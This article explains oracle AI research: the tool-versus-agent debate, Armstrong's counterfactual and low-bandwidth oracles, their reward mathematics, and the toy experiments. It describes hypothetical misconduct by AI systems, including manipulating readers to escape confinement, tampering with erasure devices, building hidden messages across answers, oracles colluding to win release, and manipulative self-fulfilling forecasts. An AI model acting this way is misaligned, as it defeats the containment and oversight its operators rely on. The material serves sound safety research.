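# Oracle AI research and the objection that tools become agents

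## What is an oracle AI, and why did researchers study it?

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence that affects the world only by answering questions. A person asks something, the system answers, and the person decides what to do next. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, first suggested the name. He and the few researchers who took up the idea mostly had in mind a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine much better than people at practically every intellectual task. The opposite of an oracle is an agent AI, which chooses actions and carries them out itself. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a charity evaluator, added the term tool AI for a program that calculates the best action and reports it to a person, without carrying it out and without any goal of its own.

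Researchers became interested in oracles because they feared agents. A superintelligent agent would have great power over the future and would use it to pursue whatever goals its programmers had given it, even badly specified ones. The Singularity Institute, a small American charity that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to address this danger directly with "Friendly AI", a system whose goals match human interests closely enough that people could safely let it act freely, but nobody knew how to build one. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), the main academic paper on oracles, starts from the observation that the general problem had proved considerably harder than expected. It then examines the narrower problem of how to use and control a machine that only answers questions.

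Bostrom also named two kinds of machine that do more than an oracle. A genie fulfils its owner's wishes, and a sovereign has an open-ended mandate to operate in the world. In his solo companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013), Stuart Armstrong called both obviously dangerous but wrote that oracles "appear more benign". An oracle's owners might use its answers selfishly or destructively, but the machine itself seems to pose no risk.

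That impression weakens once one asks how the machine arrives at an answer. Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and supporter of the Singularity Institute, debated this by phone and then by email in May and June 2011 (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Tallinn held that the main difficulty with an oracle lies in the calculation, because a sufficiently powerful system might convert the whole planet into computing hardware to produce or check an answer. He later offered a test for anyone who believes their oracle design is safe. They would ask it something really hard, such as whether P equals NP (whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve), and suppose that it prefers futures in which the question gets answered and knows the laws of physics better than its designers do. They would then have to say exactly what mechanism guarantees that the computation has no harmful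 side effects. Karnofsky thought this was a reasonable question for people who feared their oracle was unsafe, but he was picturing a different sort of program.

### Google Maps and the two-step program

People kept asking GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities to donors, to assess the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky was GiveWell's co-executive director, and *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) explains why he would not recommend the Institute. He later changed this judgement about AI risk. His second objection was that the Institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

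As he describes them, both kinds of program first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing set of data D. They differ only in what they do with the result. An agent executes A, while a tool summarises the calculation for its user by reporting what A is, what it would probably bring about along the way, and which other actions also score well.

His example was Google Maps. The software scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. Google Maps does not drive the car, and its design creates no incentive to trick the driver into accepting a route, because it isn't maximizing any quantity that rises when the driver accepts. One could fit a "utility function" (a formula that ranks outcomes by how good they are) to its behaviour after the fact,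 as one could to any behaviour, but no such formula determines what the program does.

Karnofsky believed that nearly all software works this way or easily could. Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, acted as an agent when it spoke its answers on air, but its operators could instead have had it list its top candidate answers with a score for each. He therefore thought it natural to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, would also be a tool. He based this on an intuition that intelligence always involves considering possible actions and scoring them before performing any, though he said he did not hold it with great confidence. If programmers can separate the scoring from the performing, they can leave out the instructions to perform.

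Gathering data is itself a kind of action, so Karnofsky's tool takes its data as fixed, perhaps with a few harmless ways of fetching more that its programmers have approved beforehand. If it needs other information, it can recommend collecting it and explain why. Karnofsky expected the tool to bring large benefits. People could inspect its reasoning without fearing deliberate deception, and could use it to test a proposed set of goals before installing them in any agent. He thought it might even do the Singularity Institute's research better than the Institute could.

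In the 2011 emails, Karnofsky had already written the idea out as a few lines of code. The program turns the user's request into a scoring function, predicts the outcome of each possible action, scores each prediction, and reports the action with the highest score. Tallinn replied that the prediction function worried him. If the system really was an AGI, he argued, that one function had to contain everything difficult and dangerous about it, and the other lines only obscured this. Karnofsky saw the function as only a calculation, enormously more powerful than a person's but of the same kind. He pointed out that people estimate the consequences of an act without performing it, and that a computer could do the same.

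Neither persuaded the other. I would be wrong to call this a disagreement about words, but a disagreement about words soon followed.

### Whether a tool is an oracle

In the 2011 emails Karnofsky had called his imagined program "a form of Oracle", but by 2012 he was insisting that a tool was different from an oracle. He wrote that the discussions of oracles he had seen fell into two groups. Most described an unfriendly AI with its own goal, which its makers hope to control by locking it in a box. Others described an AI whose goal is designed so carefully that it "wishes" to answer helpfully, and he thought such a goal would probably be as hard to write as Friendliness itself. A tool has no wishes. It may misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but Karnofsky saw no reason to expect manipulation from it. He read *Thinking inside the box* as assuming that an oracle is an "agent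 trapped in a box".

Readers on LessWrong, the online forum where Karnofsky had published the post, objected to this account of oracles. One of them reposted the passage as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, and a commenter there complained that Karnofsky had confused oracle AI with AI in a box. According to the commenter, "oracle" had always meant an AI whose goal is to answer questions, with examples going back to 2007, though Karnofsky treated this meaning as unusual. Another commenter thought the mistake, if it was one, made little difference, because Karnofsky wanted to distinguish his tool from both kinds of oracle.

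The complaint about usage seems right, because Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom define an oracle as an AI that only answers questions, and a program that only reports plans fits that definition whether or not it has goals. But Karnofsky also had a point about their paper, since its methods of control are mostly precautions against a machine whose goals might conflict with ours.

Armstrong answered him directly in *Tools versus agents* (2012). He doubted that the reporting step was as harmless as it looked. The best plan for a large aim would seldom be as simple as "cure all diseases"; it would be more like a long series of instructions to fund one laboratory, write to one politician and run one algorithm. People could judge such a plan only through the machine's summary, so someone has to specify what makes a summary good. If the standard is that people in the future would agree with the summary,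 a plan to lobotomise everyone, described as "cure all humans", might meet it perfectly. Armstrong concluded that writing the standard for summaries was nearly the whole problem, and that it took the place of the friendly goal an agent would need. He thought a tool was slightly safer than an agent, but that an oracle was more sensible to study.

Some of his readers defended a narrower distinction between oracles and tools. One suggested that an oracle has a lasting goal, such as answering questions well, and so might have a motive to interfere with things beyond the current question. A tool, on this view, only reports which plans score highest and has no goal that depends on what happens next. Another reader replied that this depends on how the tool scores plans, because a score that accounts for how people will react to reading a plan includes the effects of the report itself.

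Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, had raised a more basic doubt in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). He argued that answering a question can't be separated from pursuing goals, even though it feels like a simple act. Someone who tells you the time does not notice wanting anything, but they looked at a watch they had bought with money they had earned, and used a brain that evolution and childhood had shaped for such tasks. An AI would also need goals, he argued, because it has to direct its own thinking to find a good answer among countless bad ones. Karnofsky found the argument vague and said it did not explain why ordinary software works without goals.

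The distinction between oracle AI and tool AI later blurred. In *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* (2019), Steve Byrnes used "tool AI" to mean an oracle that does not improve itself. But Karnofsky had earlier been willing to put a tool through rounds of self-improvement, provided that the process stopped and produced another tool.

### The case for studying oracles

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that an oracle might well have bad goals, so they did not need to settle whether a machine can answer questions without having any goals. Its designers then face two problems, keeping its answers accurate and keeping it contained. They claim these are "strictly simpler" than the general problem of AI safety, since the designers of an agent have to worry about everything it might do in a world it is free to change.

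This contradicts Karnofsky less than it seems to, though he expected a well-designed oracle to be about as hard to build as a Friendly AI. "Strictly simpler" doesn't specify how much simpler, and the paper's own survey of solutions gives little reason to think the difference is large.

They divide those solutions into limits on what the system can do and attempts to shape its goals. Limits on capability generally mean cutting the machine off from networks and equipment, restricting its information and resources, and leaving it a narrow channel for its answers. They would physically confine every oracle, but they do not think this is enough, because somebody has to read the answers for the oracle to be useful, and it could escape through that person. In his companion paper, Armstrong warns that people can fall into traps, succumb to social engineering (manipulation that gets them to break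 their own security rules), or come to depend on the machine.

Shaping the oracle's goals would address the problem at its source, since a machine with no inclination to escape or deceive would have little need for confinement. But someone must write those goals into code, and an instruction like "stay in the box and tell the truth" leaves a lot unspecified. It doesn't define what counts as outside the box, or whether an answer is truthful if every word is correct but the reader is misled. The paper described control of motivation as promising, but said researchers understood too little about the goals of AI systems to rely on it yet.

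"Thinking Inside the Box" called its review of ways to control an oracle "generally discouraging". Its reasons for continuing were fairly modest. Hardly anyone had worked on these methods, so a little effort might bring a lot of progress, and even a list of failed ideas protects people from false confidence. Confinement also makes other precautions easier to apply. The abstract suggests only that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI while remaining potentially dangerous. Armstrong's companion paper goes further, calling oracles "strictly safer than general AIs".

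Competition gave these researchers another reason to look for a partial solution. They expected rival developers to cut corners on safety and commercial pressure to produce powerful AI before anyone had solved the general problem. If so, a method that worked only for question-answering machines could still be useful if it were ready in time.

The paper considers people whom an oracle might manipulate, but not owners who knowingly let it act because they would gain by it. A stronger box would not prevent this, because the owners can open it. Karnofsky reports that several people had already raised this idea with him, saying that developers would choose agents to gain power quickly and outrun their competitors. He did not deny that this could happen, but replied that anyone so reckless would be unlikely to slow down to use a theory of Friendliness either, and that the sensible response was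 security against people who might launch unsafe agents.

Very few people were involved in this research. In 2011, Tallinn said he knew of between two and five research groups that took the safety of advanced AI seriously, depending on how one counted, and oracles were only one of their interests. *Thinking inside the box*, whose three authors all worked at Oxford, appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Minds and Machines*, but much of the argument around it took place in blog posts and the comments below them. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute, read Karnofsky's criticisms in draft and conceded that the Institute had not yet published a clear answer to those he considered mistaken, including the one about tool AI. Armstrong kept working on oracles and later proposed the counterfactual oracle, which earns its reward only in the rare cases where nobody reads its answer.

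## How do the counterfactual and low-bandwidth oracles work?

Suppose that investors ask an oracle what a company's shares will be worth in a week. Its designers built it to maximise a reward, a score it receives if its answer turns out to be right. The oracle could earn the reward by working out how the business is doing. If enough people trust it, it could also earn the reward by answering "nothing", because investors would then sell, which might bankrupt the company and make the shares worthless. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) use a case like this in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* to show that a machine can have a reason to change the world even if it only answers questions.

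The oracle in this example gains by influencing people because its reward depends on what happens after they read its answer. Bankrupting a company is a fairly mild result. A very capable machine might find that it can most reliably get a high score by writing a message that persuades its reader to let it out of its box, since it could then take control of the scoring.

Armstrong and O'Rorke's *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2018) presents two designs meant to prevent this. The counterfactual oracle gains nothing by influencing readers, because it earns no reward for an answer that anyone reads. The low-bandwidth oracle earns rewards for answers that people read, but it can only choose from a short list that people judged safe beforehand, so it has few ways to influence anyone.

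Armstrong had sketched these ideas in a draft paper two years earlier. *Three Oracle designs* (Armstrong, 2016), the post that introduced the draft, describes a Counterfactually Unread Agent, a Verified Selective Agent and a Virtual-world Time-bounded Agent. The first two seem to be early versions of the two oracles. Armstrong concluded in the draft that slight flaws in the implementation would undermine the third agent but not the other two, and the later paper leaves it out.

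The paper's first version appeared in 2017. Armstrong's announcement, *Oracle paper*, compares the problem to one in cryptography. Alice wants her oracle to answer her question, but she must stop it from passing key information to an eavesdropper, Eve. The low-bandwidth oracle was then called the "on-policy" oracle, meaning that its reward depends on what happens when people read its answers.

### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

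The counterfactual oracle relies on a piece of mathematics that Armstrong had set out in an earlier blog post, *False thermodynamic miracles*. He imagined a signal travelling down a wire through a noisy gas. The signal almost always gets through, but there is a minute chance that the random motion of the molecules will overwrite it. Call this accident X. The designers give the AI a goal under which every world without the accident is worth the same fixed amount, whatever the AI does. The AI then maximises

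P(not X) × C + P(X) × u(X, A)

where C is the fixed amount, u is the goal that the designers want the AI to pursue, and A covers whatever else matters to that goal. The AI cannot change the first term. P(X), the probability of the accident, only scales the second term up or down. The best action is therefore whichever one would be best if the accident were certain, even if its real probability is one in a billion.

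This works even if the oracle's beliefs are all true. People choosing between two equally priced insurance policies compare what each would pay if their luggage went missing, even though they fully expect it to arrive, because the choice makes no difference if it does. Similarly, an oracle could correctly calculate that people will almost certainly read its answer and still choose the answer that would score best if they did not read it.

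Armstrong applied this to oracles in *An Oracle standard trick*. He recommended that designers by default pass an oracle's output through a random process of this kind, so that the oracle acts as if nobody will ever read its message. Some designs could not use the trick directly, such as those that measure accuracy by how a reader reacts. For these, he suggested isolating the first reader from everyone else and having the oracle act as if a nuclear bomb would go off before that reader could speak to anyone.

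In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, the accident becomes an erasure event, a randomly chosen case in which the system hides the answer from people and scores it automatically. One question goes as follows:

1. Someone asks the question, and the oracle writes an answer that nobody can see yet.
2. A random device decides whether an erasure happens. The oracle can neither predict nor influence the result.
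3. If there is no erasure, the oracle's reward is zero however good the answer is. The episode ends, and only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits until the true outcome is available, and sets the reward by comparing the two.

In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, mostly researchers at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, describe the random device as a biased coin that puts the system into "read mode" or "reward mode". They draw each mode as a diagram in which arrows stand for causes. In the diagram of an ordinary question-answering system, one arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world and another from the state of the world to the reward, so the system can raise its reward by changing the world. In read mode, the state of the world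 does not affect the reward. In reward mode it does, but the answer cannot affect the world. The oracle therefore never has both the incentive and the ability to influence events at the same time.

In their other paper, Everitt and colleagues draw the same design as a single diagram with two copies of the world. People read the answer in only one copy, and the reward depends only on the other. The design is called "counterfactual" because, whenever people read an answer, a world that did not happen determines which answer is best.

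The design also requires episodic reward, which depends on one question only, so that the oracle gains nothing by planning across questions. A reader of Armstrong's 2017 announcement asked what would stop an oracle from answering every question with the same manipulative message. The reader suggested that Alice would eventually read it, release the machine, and give it the maximum reward. Armstrong replied that if Alice is going to read the message, the episode ends before she does, so her response can't affect the reward for that question. The reader then asked whether he was assuming that the AI would behave well. Armstrong answered that the designers choose the reward, so in theory they can make it episodic. Critics later discussed whether training would actually produce a machine that pursues only the reward for the current question.

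### Why the best answer is an honest forecast

Removing the incentive to manipulate would be of little use if the oracle then had no reason to be accurate. Armstrong and O'Rorke define the reward as

R = I_E · S(F, o)

Here E is the erasure event, and I_E equals 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. F is the quantity that people want to forecast, such as a company's profit, and o is the oracle's output. S is a proper scoring rule, a reward formula under which stating one's true expectation earns the most on average. They use minus the squared error:

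S(F, o) = −(F − o)²

Suppose a company will earn either 4 or 8, with equal probability, if nobody reads the forecast. An oracle that answers 6 is always wrong by 2 and scores −4. An oracle that answers 8 scores 0 half the time and −16 the other half, an average of −8. The best answer is 6, the average of the possible outcomes.

An oracle with the same beliefs can give different answers under different scoring rules. Suppose it believes a company has a 60% chance of earning 0 and a 40% chance of earning 10. The expected profit is 4, which is also the answer that scores best on average under the squared-error rule. If the designers used the absolute size of the error instead, the oracle would do best by answering 0, and people who took this for the expected profit would badly underestimate the company.

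The general result follows in two steps. The reward is zero without an erasure, so the oracle's average reward is P(E), the probability of an erasure, multiplied by its average score when an erasure happens. The oracle cannot change P(E), which leaves only the average score. For squared errors, that average equals

−Var(F | E) − (E(F | E) − o)²

where Var(F | E) is the variance of the outcome when nobody reads the answer, a measure of how unpredictable it is, and E(F | E) is its expected value in the same circumstances. The oracle can only affect the last term, which is highest when o = E(F | E). So its best answer is the expected value of the outcome if nobody reads the prediction.

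When people read an ordinary oracle's answer, the outcome and its variance depend on o. Under this formula, the oracle can then improve its score either by forecasting better or by making the world easier to forecast. For example, it could give an answer that drives a company into bankruptcy, because a bankrupt company is very easy to forecast. The erasure removes the second option because an answer that nobody sees cannot affect how predictable the outcome is.

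The random device has to be out of the oracle's reach for a similar reason. Under the squared-error rule, the highest reward an oracle can get for an erased answer is zero, and its reward for an answer that people read is always zero. Unless its forecasts are perfect, it would get a higher average reward if erasures never happened, so an oracle that could tamper with the device would have a reason to prevent them. Changing the constant reward for read answers wouldn't solve this, because a low enough reward would give the oracle a reason to cause erasures instead.

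### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rorke tested the counterfactual design on a small neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. The network had one hidden layer of 128 units and had to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Those profits partly followed the published prediction, as they might if investors put money into companies with good forecasts.

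Suppose a company would earn 6 if nobody read the oracle's prediction. If people do read it, the company earns 0.7 times that 6 plus 0.6 times the number the oracle announced. If the oracle announces 6, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so a forecast that would have been exactly right if nobody had read it turns out too low.

Raising the forecast to 7.8 does not fix this, because profits then rise to 8.88. If the oracle announces 8.88, they rise to about 9.53. The forecasts catch up with the profits only at 10.5, where 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. This is the self-consistent prediction, the one that comes true when people read it. The same arithmetic gives the squared error for several possible announcements:

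| Announced profit | Actual profit if people read it | Squared error if people read it | Squared error if nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 17.64 | 36 |
| 6 | 7.8 | 3.24 | 0 |
| 8 | 9.0 | 1 | 4 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 | 20.25 |
| 12 | 11.4 | 0.36 | 36 |

An oracle rewarded for its published forecasts would do best by announcing 10.5. The counterfactual oracle does best by announcing 6, because only the last column counts towards its reward.

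In the experiment, the network's error fell to zero on the forecasts that nobody read, but further training could not remove the error on those that people did read. The network was rewarded for predicting what each company would earn if nobody saw the forecast, and it learned to do so correctly. When people saw the forecast of 6, their reaction changed the company's profit to 7.8, which caused the remaining error of 1.8.

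An investor who understands the design and knows how the market responds to forecasts can read "6" and work out that profits will be nearer 8. Anyone who takes the number as a plain prediction will be wrong, even though the oracle had no incentive to mislead them.

The experiment tests little beyond the learning rule. Its network, with 128 hidden units, has no model of investors and could not compose a persuasive message. The result shows that a system which learns only from erased answers will come to predict what happens when nobody reads its answer, as the mathematics implies. It gives no evidence about whether a superintelligent machine would keep to the rules of the setup.

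Armstrong later built a simpler simulation that shows what can happen without erasures. In each of 10,000 rounds, a program had to predict a number between −5 and 5, and its prediction influenced the number that came up. One version ignored its own influence and predicted the average of all earlier results. In 69.3% of 1,000 runs it settled on 4, which was self-consistent but left an average squared error of 16, because the results around 4 varied widely. In the other runs it sank to −5, the lowest prediction allowed, and stayed there with an error of 9. Armstrong then gave the same learning method a one-in-ten chance of an erasure in each round and let it learn only from the rounds with erasures. It quickly settled on 1, the correct expected value for a round in which nobody saw its prediction.

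### Choosing questions for a counterfactual oracle

The counterfactual oracle is most useful when reading the answer makes little difference to the outcome. Tomorrow's rainfall, for example, will be the same whether or not anyone reads the forecast. For other questions, people have to make sure the information they want would exist even if no one read the answer.

*Contest* (Armstrong, 2019), which announces prizes for good questions to put to an oracle, gives the example of a funder deciding which of a million AI safety projects to support. Asking which project will do best doesn't help, because the oracle predicts what happens if its answer is erased unread, and in that case the project may never be funded. Instead, the funder promises that if an erasure happens, they will choose two teams at random, support both for a year, and compare the results. They then ask which team the oracle predicts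 would beat the others most consistently. The oracle is therefore predicting the result of a trial that the funder will probably never run. The funder must still intend to keep the promise, because the prediction depends on what they would do after an erasure.

Repeating a question after an erasure causes another difficulty. Alice knows when an erasure has happened because she gets no answer, so she will naturally want to ask again. If she does and reads the second answer, the oracle has influenced the world in which its first answer is rewarded. Armstrong's rules therefore forbid her from asking again. A reader of his 2017 announcement suggested instead that the oracle could answer as if all its future answers, not just the current one, would go unread.

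Armstrong thought this possible but unattractive. If the chance of one erasure is ε, the chance of n erasures in a row is εⁿ. If ε is one in 100, three erasures in a row would happen once in a million attempts, and every answer would describe that very strange world, in which Alice had grown extremely frustrated with her oracle. He preferred to make erasures rarer and keep the ban on repeated questions.

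### The cost of erasures in data

Rare erasures mean that Alice loses few answers, but they slow down training. If the system erases one answer in 100, the oracle gets on average one training signal per 100 questions, so collecting 10,000 examples would take about a million questions. A user who asks one question a week would produce a usable score about every two years, and later still when the outcome is slow to arrive. Erasing answers more often, such as half the time, would speed up training but leave people with fewer answers.

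The zeros for read answers can also interfere with learning. In the discussion under *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles*, one participant pointed out that a learning system would mostly receive a reward of zero and only occasionally a real score, and worried that so many misleading zeros might stop it from learning anything. Under the squared-error rule, zero is the highest possible score, so a program that used those zeros as real feedback would treat every answer people had read as perfect. Another participant suggested skipping the training step when people read the answer, and the first agreed that this would work.

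They also discussed training the oracle on ordinary data first and using erasures only to keep it up to date, which would considerably reduce the number of erasures needed. Records of past profits, for instance, come from a time when nobody was reading the oracle's forecasts. With enough such records, an oracle might be useful before its first erasure.

Erasures are still useful because the world changes, and a pattern that held in old records may fail on new questions. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had developed a closely related method that he called counterfactual oversight. As he explains in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, people often cannot label every case that a system handles, so they label a small random fraction and train on those. They choose these cases at random only after the system has given its answer. If the system cannot predict the choice, it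 cannot behave differently on the cases used for training.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often wrote about AI safety on LessWrong, made the connection to supervised learning explicit in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019). Supervised learning trains a system on examples with known correct answers, and "online" means that training continues while the system is in use. For Dai, an erasure is an episode that the random device has picked for training. The correct answer must come from a process that the oracle has not influenced, and the oracle's output must stay locked away until it is compared with that answer.

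The counterfactual oracle is mostly ordinary machine learning, with a strict rule about who may see an answer before the system has scored it. Training on one answer in 100 can be enough because the oracle has to treat every question as though its answer might be erased and scored. What it learns from erased answers therefore carries over to the answers people read.

Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a machine that models an imaginary world differing from the real one in chosen ways, finds the best action there, and performs that action in reality. In his counterfactual oracle, the erasures happen only in the imaginary world, so people can read every answer. But the accuracy of the answers then depends on how well the machine models a situation that never occurs.

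### Choosing from a short list

The low-bandwidth oracle needs no erasures. People read its answer, act on it, find out whether it was right, and reward the oracle accordingly, so every question can yield a training signal. But this restores the incentive that the counterfactual design removes, because the reward depends on what people do after reading the answer, so safety has to come from restricting what the oracle can tell them.

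Bandwidth here means the amount of information in an answer, measured in bits. A choice between two options carries one bit, and each extra bit doubles the number of options, so five bits allow 32 answers and ten bits allow 1,024. A careful person can check 32 answers for one that might persuade a reader to do something disastrous. A single line of eighty lower-case letters and spaces, however, could be any of about 10¹¹⁴ messages, which is far too many for anyone to check.

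The operators write a list of allowed answers before they ask the question. They consider what could happen if the oracle gave each answer, even for the worst possible reason, and remove any that could be dangerous. A malicious oracle could still choose the most harmful answer left on the list, but no other. The protection therefore depends on how well the operators judge which answers are dangerous.

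For the answers to be useful, announcing an answer must also not change which answer is best. Suppose engineers ask which of 32 parts caused an engine to fail. The oracle's answer cannot alter which part broke, so the engineers can inspect the engine and reward the oracle fairly. But suppose investors ask which of two companies will earn more. The first will earn 10 in any case. The second will earn 12 if the oracle names it, because investors will rush to buy its shares, and 6 if it doesn't. Whichever company the oracle names will earn more than the other, so the oracle collects its reward either way, and the investors don't learn which company was stronger to begin with.

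In a case like this, the oracle's answer is a self-fulfilling prophecy. In his contest announcement, Armstrong accepted that this can happen with the low-bandwidth design, but argued that a short list limits the damage. People have already considered both answers and found either acceptable. The condition therefore does more to protect the answer's accuracy than the askers' safety.

Armstrong's example of the million projects works here too, with a different procedure. The funder asks the oracle to name a team, picks a rival team at random, and rewards the oracle if, after a year, the funder judges that the oracle's team did better. The comparison is fair only if the funder doesn't favour a team because the oracle picked it. A choice among a million teams carries about twenty bits, so a funder who trusted only five-bit answers would first have to cut the candidates to 32.

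In his number-guessing simulation, a short list of allowed predictions kept a program from finding a way to cheat. He added a "cheating" prediction at exactly 2.5, which gave a perfect score and represented tricking a person or hacking the scoring system. One program could choose among 101 predictions, from −5 to 5 in steps of 0.1. It tried them all, found the cheat, and used it in every remaining round. Another could choose only among the eleven whole numbers in that range, so it never found the cheat. It settled on −2 in about half of the runs and −3 in the others, with an average squared error of 1.

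The short list also kept the program from choosing the best honest prediction, −2.5, which had an error of only 0.25. The list excluded the cheat because Armstrong had placed the cheat between two whole numbers. In a real application, people would have to find the dangerous answers themselves and keep them off the list.

A short list of approved answers offers little protection if the oracle can plan across many questions. Five bits can encode any letter of the alphabet, so an oracle with a long-term aim could spell out a persuasive message one answer at a time, even if each answer was approved and looked harmless. Episodic reward is meant to prevent this. The reward for each question arrives before the episode ends, and nothing that happens later can raise it, so the oracle has no reason to accept a worse score now in order to complete a message later.

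The same danger appears when people use several oracles at once. Suppose the operators trust answers of up to five bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs ten. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each oracle chooses from 32 safe options, but together they can produce any of 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations, which nobody has checked. If the operators must read both halves before they can score either, neither reward is settled when they combine the halves. Each oracle could then supply half of a message that persuades the operators to release them both, after which both could collect far more reward than honest answers would have earned.

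Armstrong and O'Rorke allow the split only if the operators can check each half separately. The operators would run the first oracle, verify its five bits, give it its reward and shut it down before starting the second. By the time anyone reads the full answer, the first oracle has nothing left to gain from it. The best questions for a low-bandwidth oracle are therefore ones that people can break into small parts, verifying the answers one at a time.

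## What technical problems did the oracle designs meet?

Armstrong's two designs work only if people can define a good answer precisely enough to reward it. Yudkowsky had argued in 2012, before either design existed, that writing such a definition was most of the difficulty. He was replying to Karnofsky's essay on tool AI, and he thought the tool sounded safe mainly because Karnofsky had described it in English.

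### What "just make suggestions" leaves out

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky examined the code Karnofsky had used to sketch his tool. The sketch scores every possible action and reports the best one, which real software cannot do. Google Maps, for example, doesn't check every route. Yudkowsky said he would start building a route planner from A*, a standard search method that uses estimates of the remaining distance to avoid exploring unpromising routes. Faster versions of A* guarantee only that the route is within a known factor of the best one. The route the driver sees therefore depends partly on the request and partly on what the search method finds easily.

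That second influence grows as problems get harder. Researchers took about thirty years to write a program that solves any Rubik's Cube position in at most twenty moves, although anyone can check a solution by turning the cube. Yudkowsky inferred that an oracle able to improve on such results would have to do original computer science and write its own code, not just plan as a human does on faster hardware.

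He counted four parts of Karnofsky's tool that nobody knew how to build. The tool had to understand what the user wanted, model the world well enough to predict the results of an action, find a good plan without trying every possible one, and explain that plan to the user. He called these parts "magical", meaning only that no one had yet said how they would work.

An oracle's plan can be hard to explain to people. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn, its full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. Yudkowsky wrote that if an oracle recommended a DNA sequence whose protein would cure cancer, people could not check for themselves that the protein would even fold into the predicted shape. The obvious remedy is to reward the oracle for plans that people understand, and he used an example from a commenter called Viliam_Bur to show how this could go wrong.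 A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The oracle answers that there is none and that death is certain and near. The patient believes it and commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost and makes the prediction accurate.

Other scoring rules fail differently. An oracle rewarded for good outcomes might tell the patient something false if believing it would lead to an outcome the oracle counts as good. One rewarded for the patient's happiness might talk the patient into taking drugs. Yudkowsky did not claim any particular failure was certain, but he concluded that "just make suggestions" was still only an English phrase, and that turning it into safe mathematics would take nearly the same skills as building a Friendly AI.

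Armstrong's later designs avoid much of this by limiting what the oracle has to do. A counterfactual oracle that forecasts a company's profit doesn't have to understand its user, make a plan or explain anything. It would also get no reward for an answer that the patient reads, so it would have no reason to drive the patient to despair. But it couldn't advise the patient either, only forecast what would happen to someone who heard nothing from it. Yudkowsky's objection remained unanswered for Karnofsky's tool, which was supposed to find plans and explain them. Forecasting oracles avoided most of the objection but were considerably less useful.

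### Finding questions worth asking

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, the 2017 version of their paper, Armstrong and O'Rorke restrict the counterfactual oracle to questions whose answers an automatic system can score. For example, asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone would actually test the treatment after an erasure.

Within that limit, the answers can be long. Operators can ask many questions in one episode and add up the scores. They can also ask which outcome is most likely and how likely it is. One suitable reward, given only after an erasure, is 2oI − o², where o is the probability the oracle states and I is 1 if the outcome it named happens and 0 if not. If the named outcome has true probability p, the oracle maximizes its expected reward by stating p, and that expected reward is p². If the chance of rain is 60%, the expected reward is 0.36 for naming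 rain and 0.16 for naming dry weather, so the oracle names rain and states a probability of 60%.

The low-bandwidth oracle can take vaguer questions, because people see its answer and can use their own judgement to reward it. Armstrong and O'Rorke suggest that a sufficiently intelligent oracle could work out what its operators wanted without being given a written definition.

A counterfactual answer can also satisfy every rule and still be about the wrong situation. It assumes that nobody reads it, which is false for anyone reading it. Heitzig (2026) argues in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that such an answer "describes the wrong world" if the outcome depends on what readers believe. He doesn't want to go back to asking for a number that comes true once people read it, because there may be several. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed,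 and her investors will read the answer too. Either 10% or 90% would come true if announced, so an oracle that picks one of them is making a decision about her company.

Heitzig's solution is for the oracle to report the smallest range that stays correct however its readers narrow it down and act on it. In Armstrong and O'Rorke's experiment, a company earned 6 if nobody saw a forecast, and the self-consistent forecast was 10.5. If investors treat a range as some number within it, Heitzig's rule gives the range from 6 to 10.5. The company earns 7.8 if investors act on 6 and 10.5 if they act on 10.5, and both profits fall within the range. The rule determines the range, so the oracle has no choice of answer. However, the answer is less precise, and it is harder to train an oracle to give it because proper scoring rules work poorly for ranges.

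In 2019, Armstrong had tried to find out how much useful work people could get from the original designs. In *Contest*, he offered $350 for the best question for each oracle and $300 for interesting ideas that didn't quite work. Entrants had to say which design they were using. After seeing some of the answers, he also asked them to specify how long an episode would last and how the system would calculate the outcome. Each oracle could run only once per episode.

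Wei Dai suggested asking a counterfactual oracle to predict the best posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, over some future period. After an erasure, the system would wait for the real posts and score the oracle on how closely its text resembled those with the most votes. People write these posts anyway, so the erasure requires almost no extra work. Reading the predicted posts early would change what people write later, but Heitzig's complaint matters little here because readers want the ideas and would not mind if the forecast turned out false.

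A participant called cousin_it proposed a more general design. The operators promise that, if the oracle gives no answer, they will spend a week watching events and then write the most useful message they can to their past selves. They ask the oracle to predict that message, which might contain scientific papers or the locations of disasters.

Armstrong had asked for safe questions to put to an oracle. Dai, one of the strongest entrants, used such questions in "Superintelligent Agents" to turn an oracle into an agent. The operators ask the oracle what a committee of people would recommend doing next, and then do it. The committee can also recommend more questions, so it can have the oracle predict the results of several actions before choosing one.

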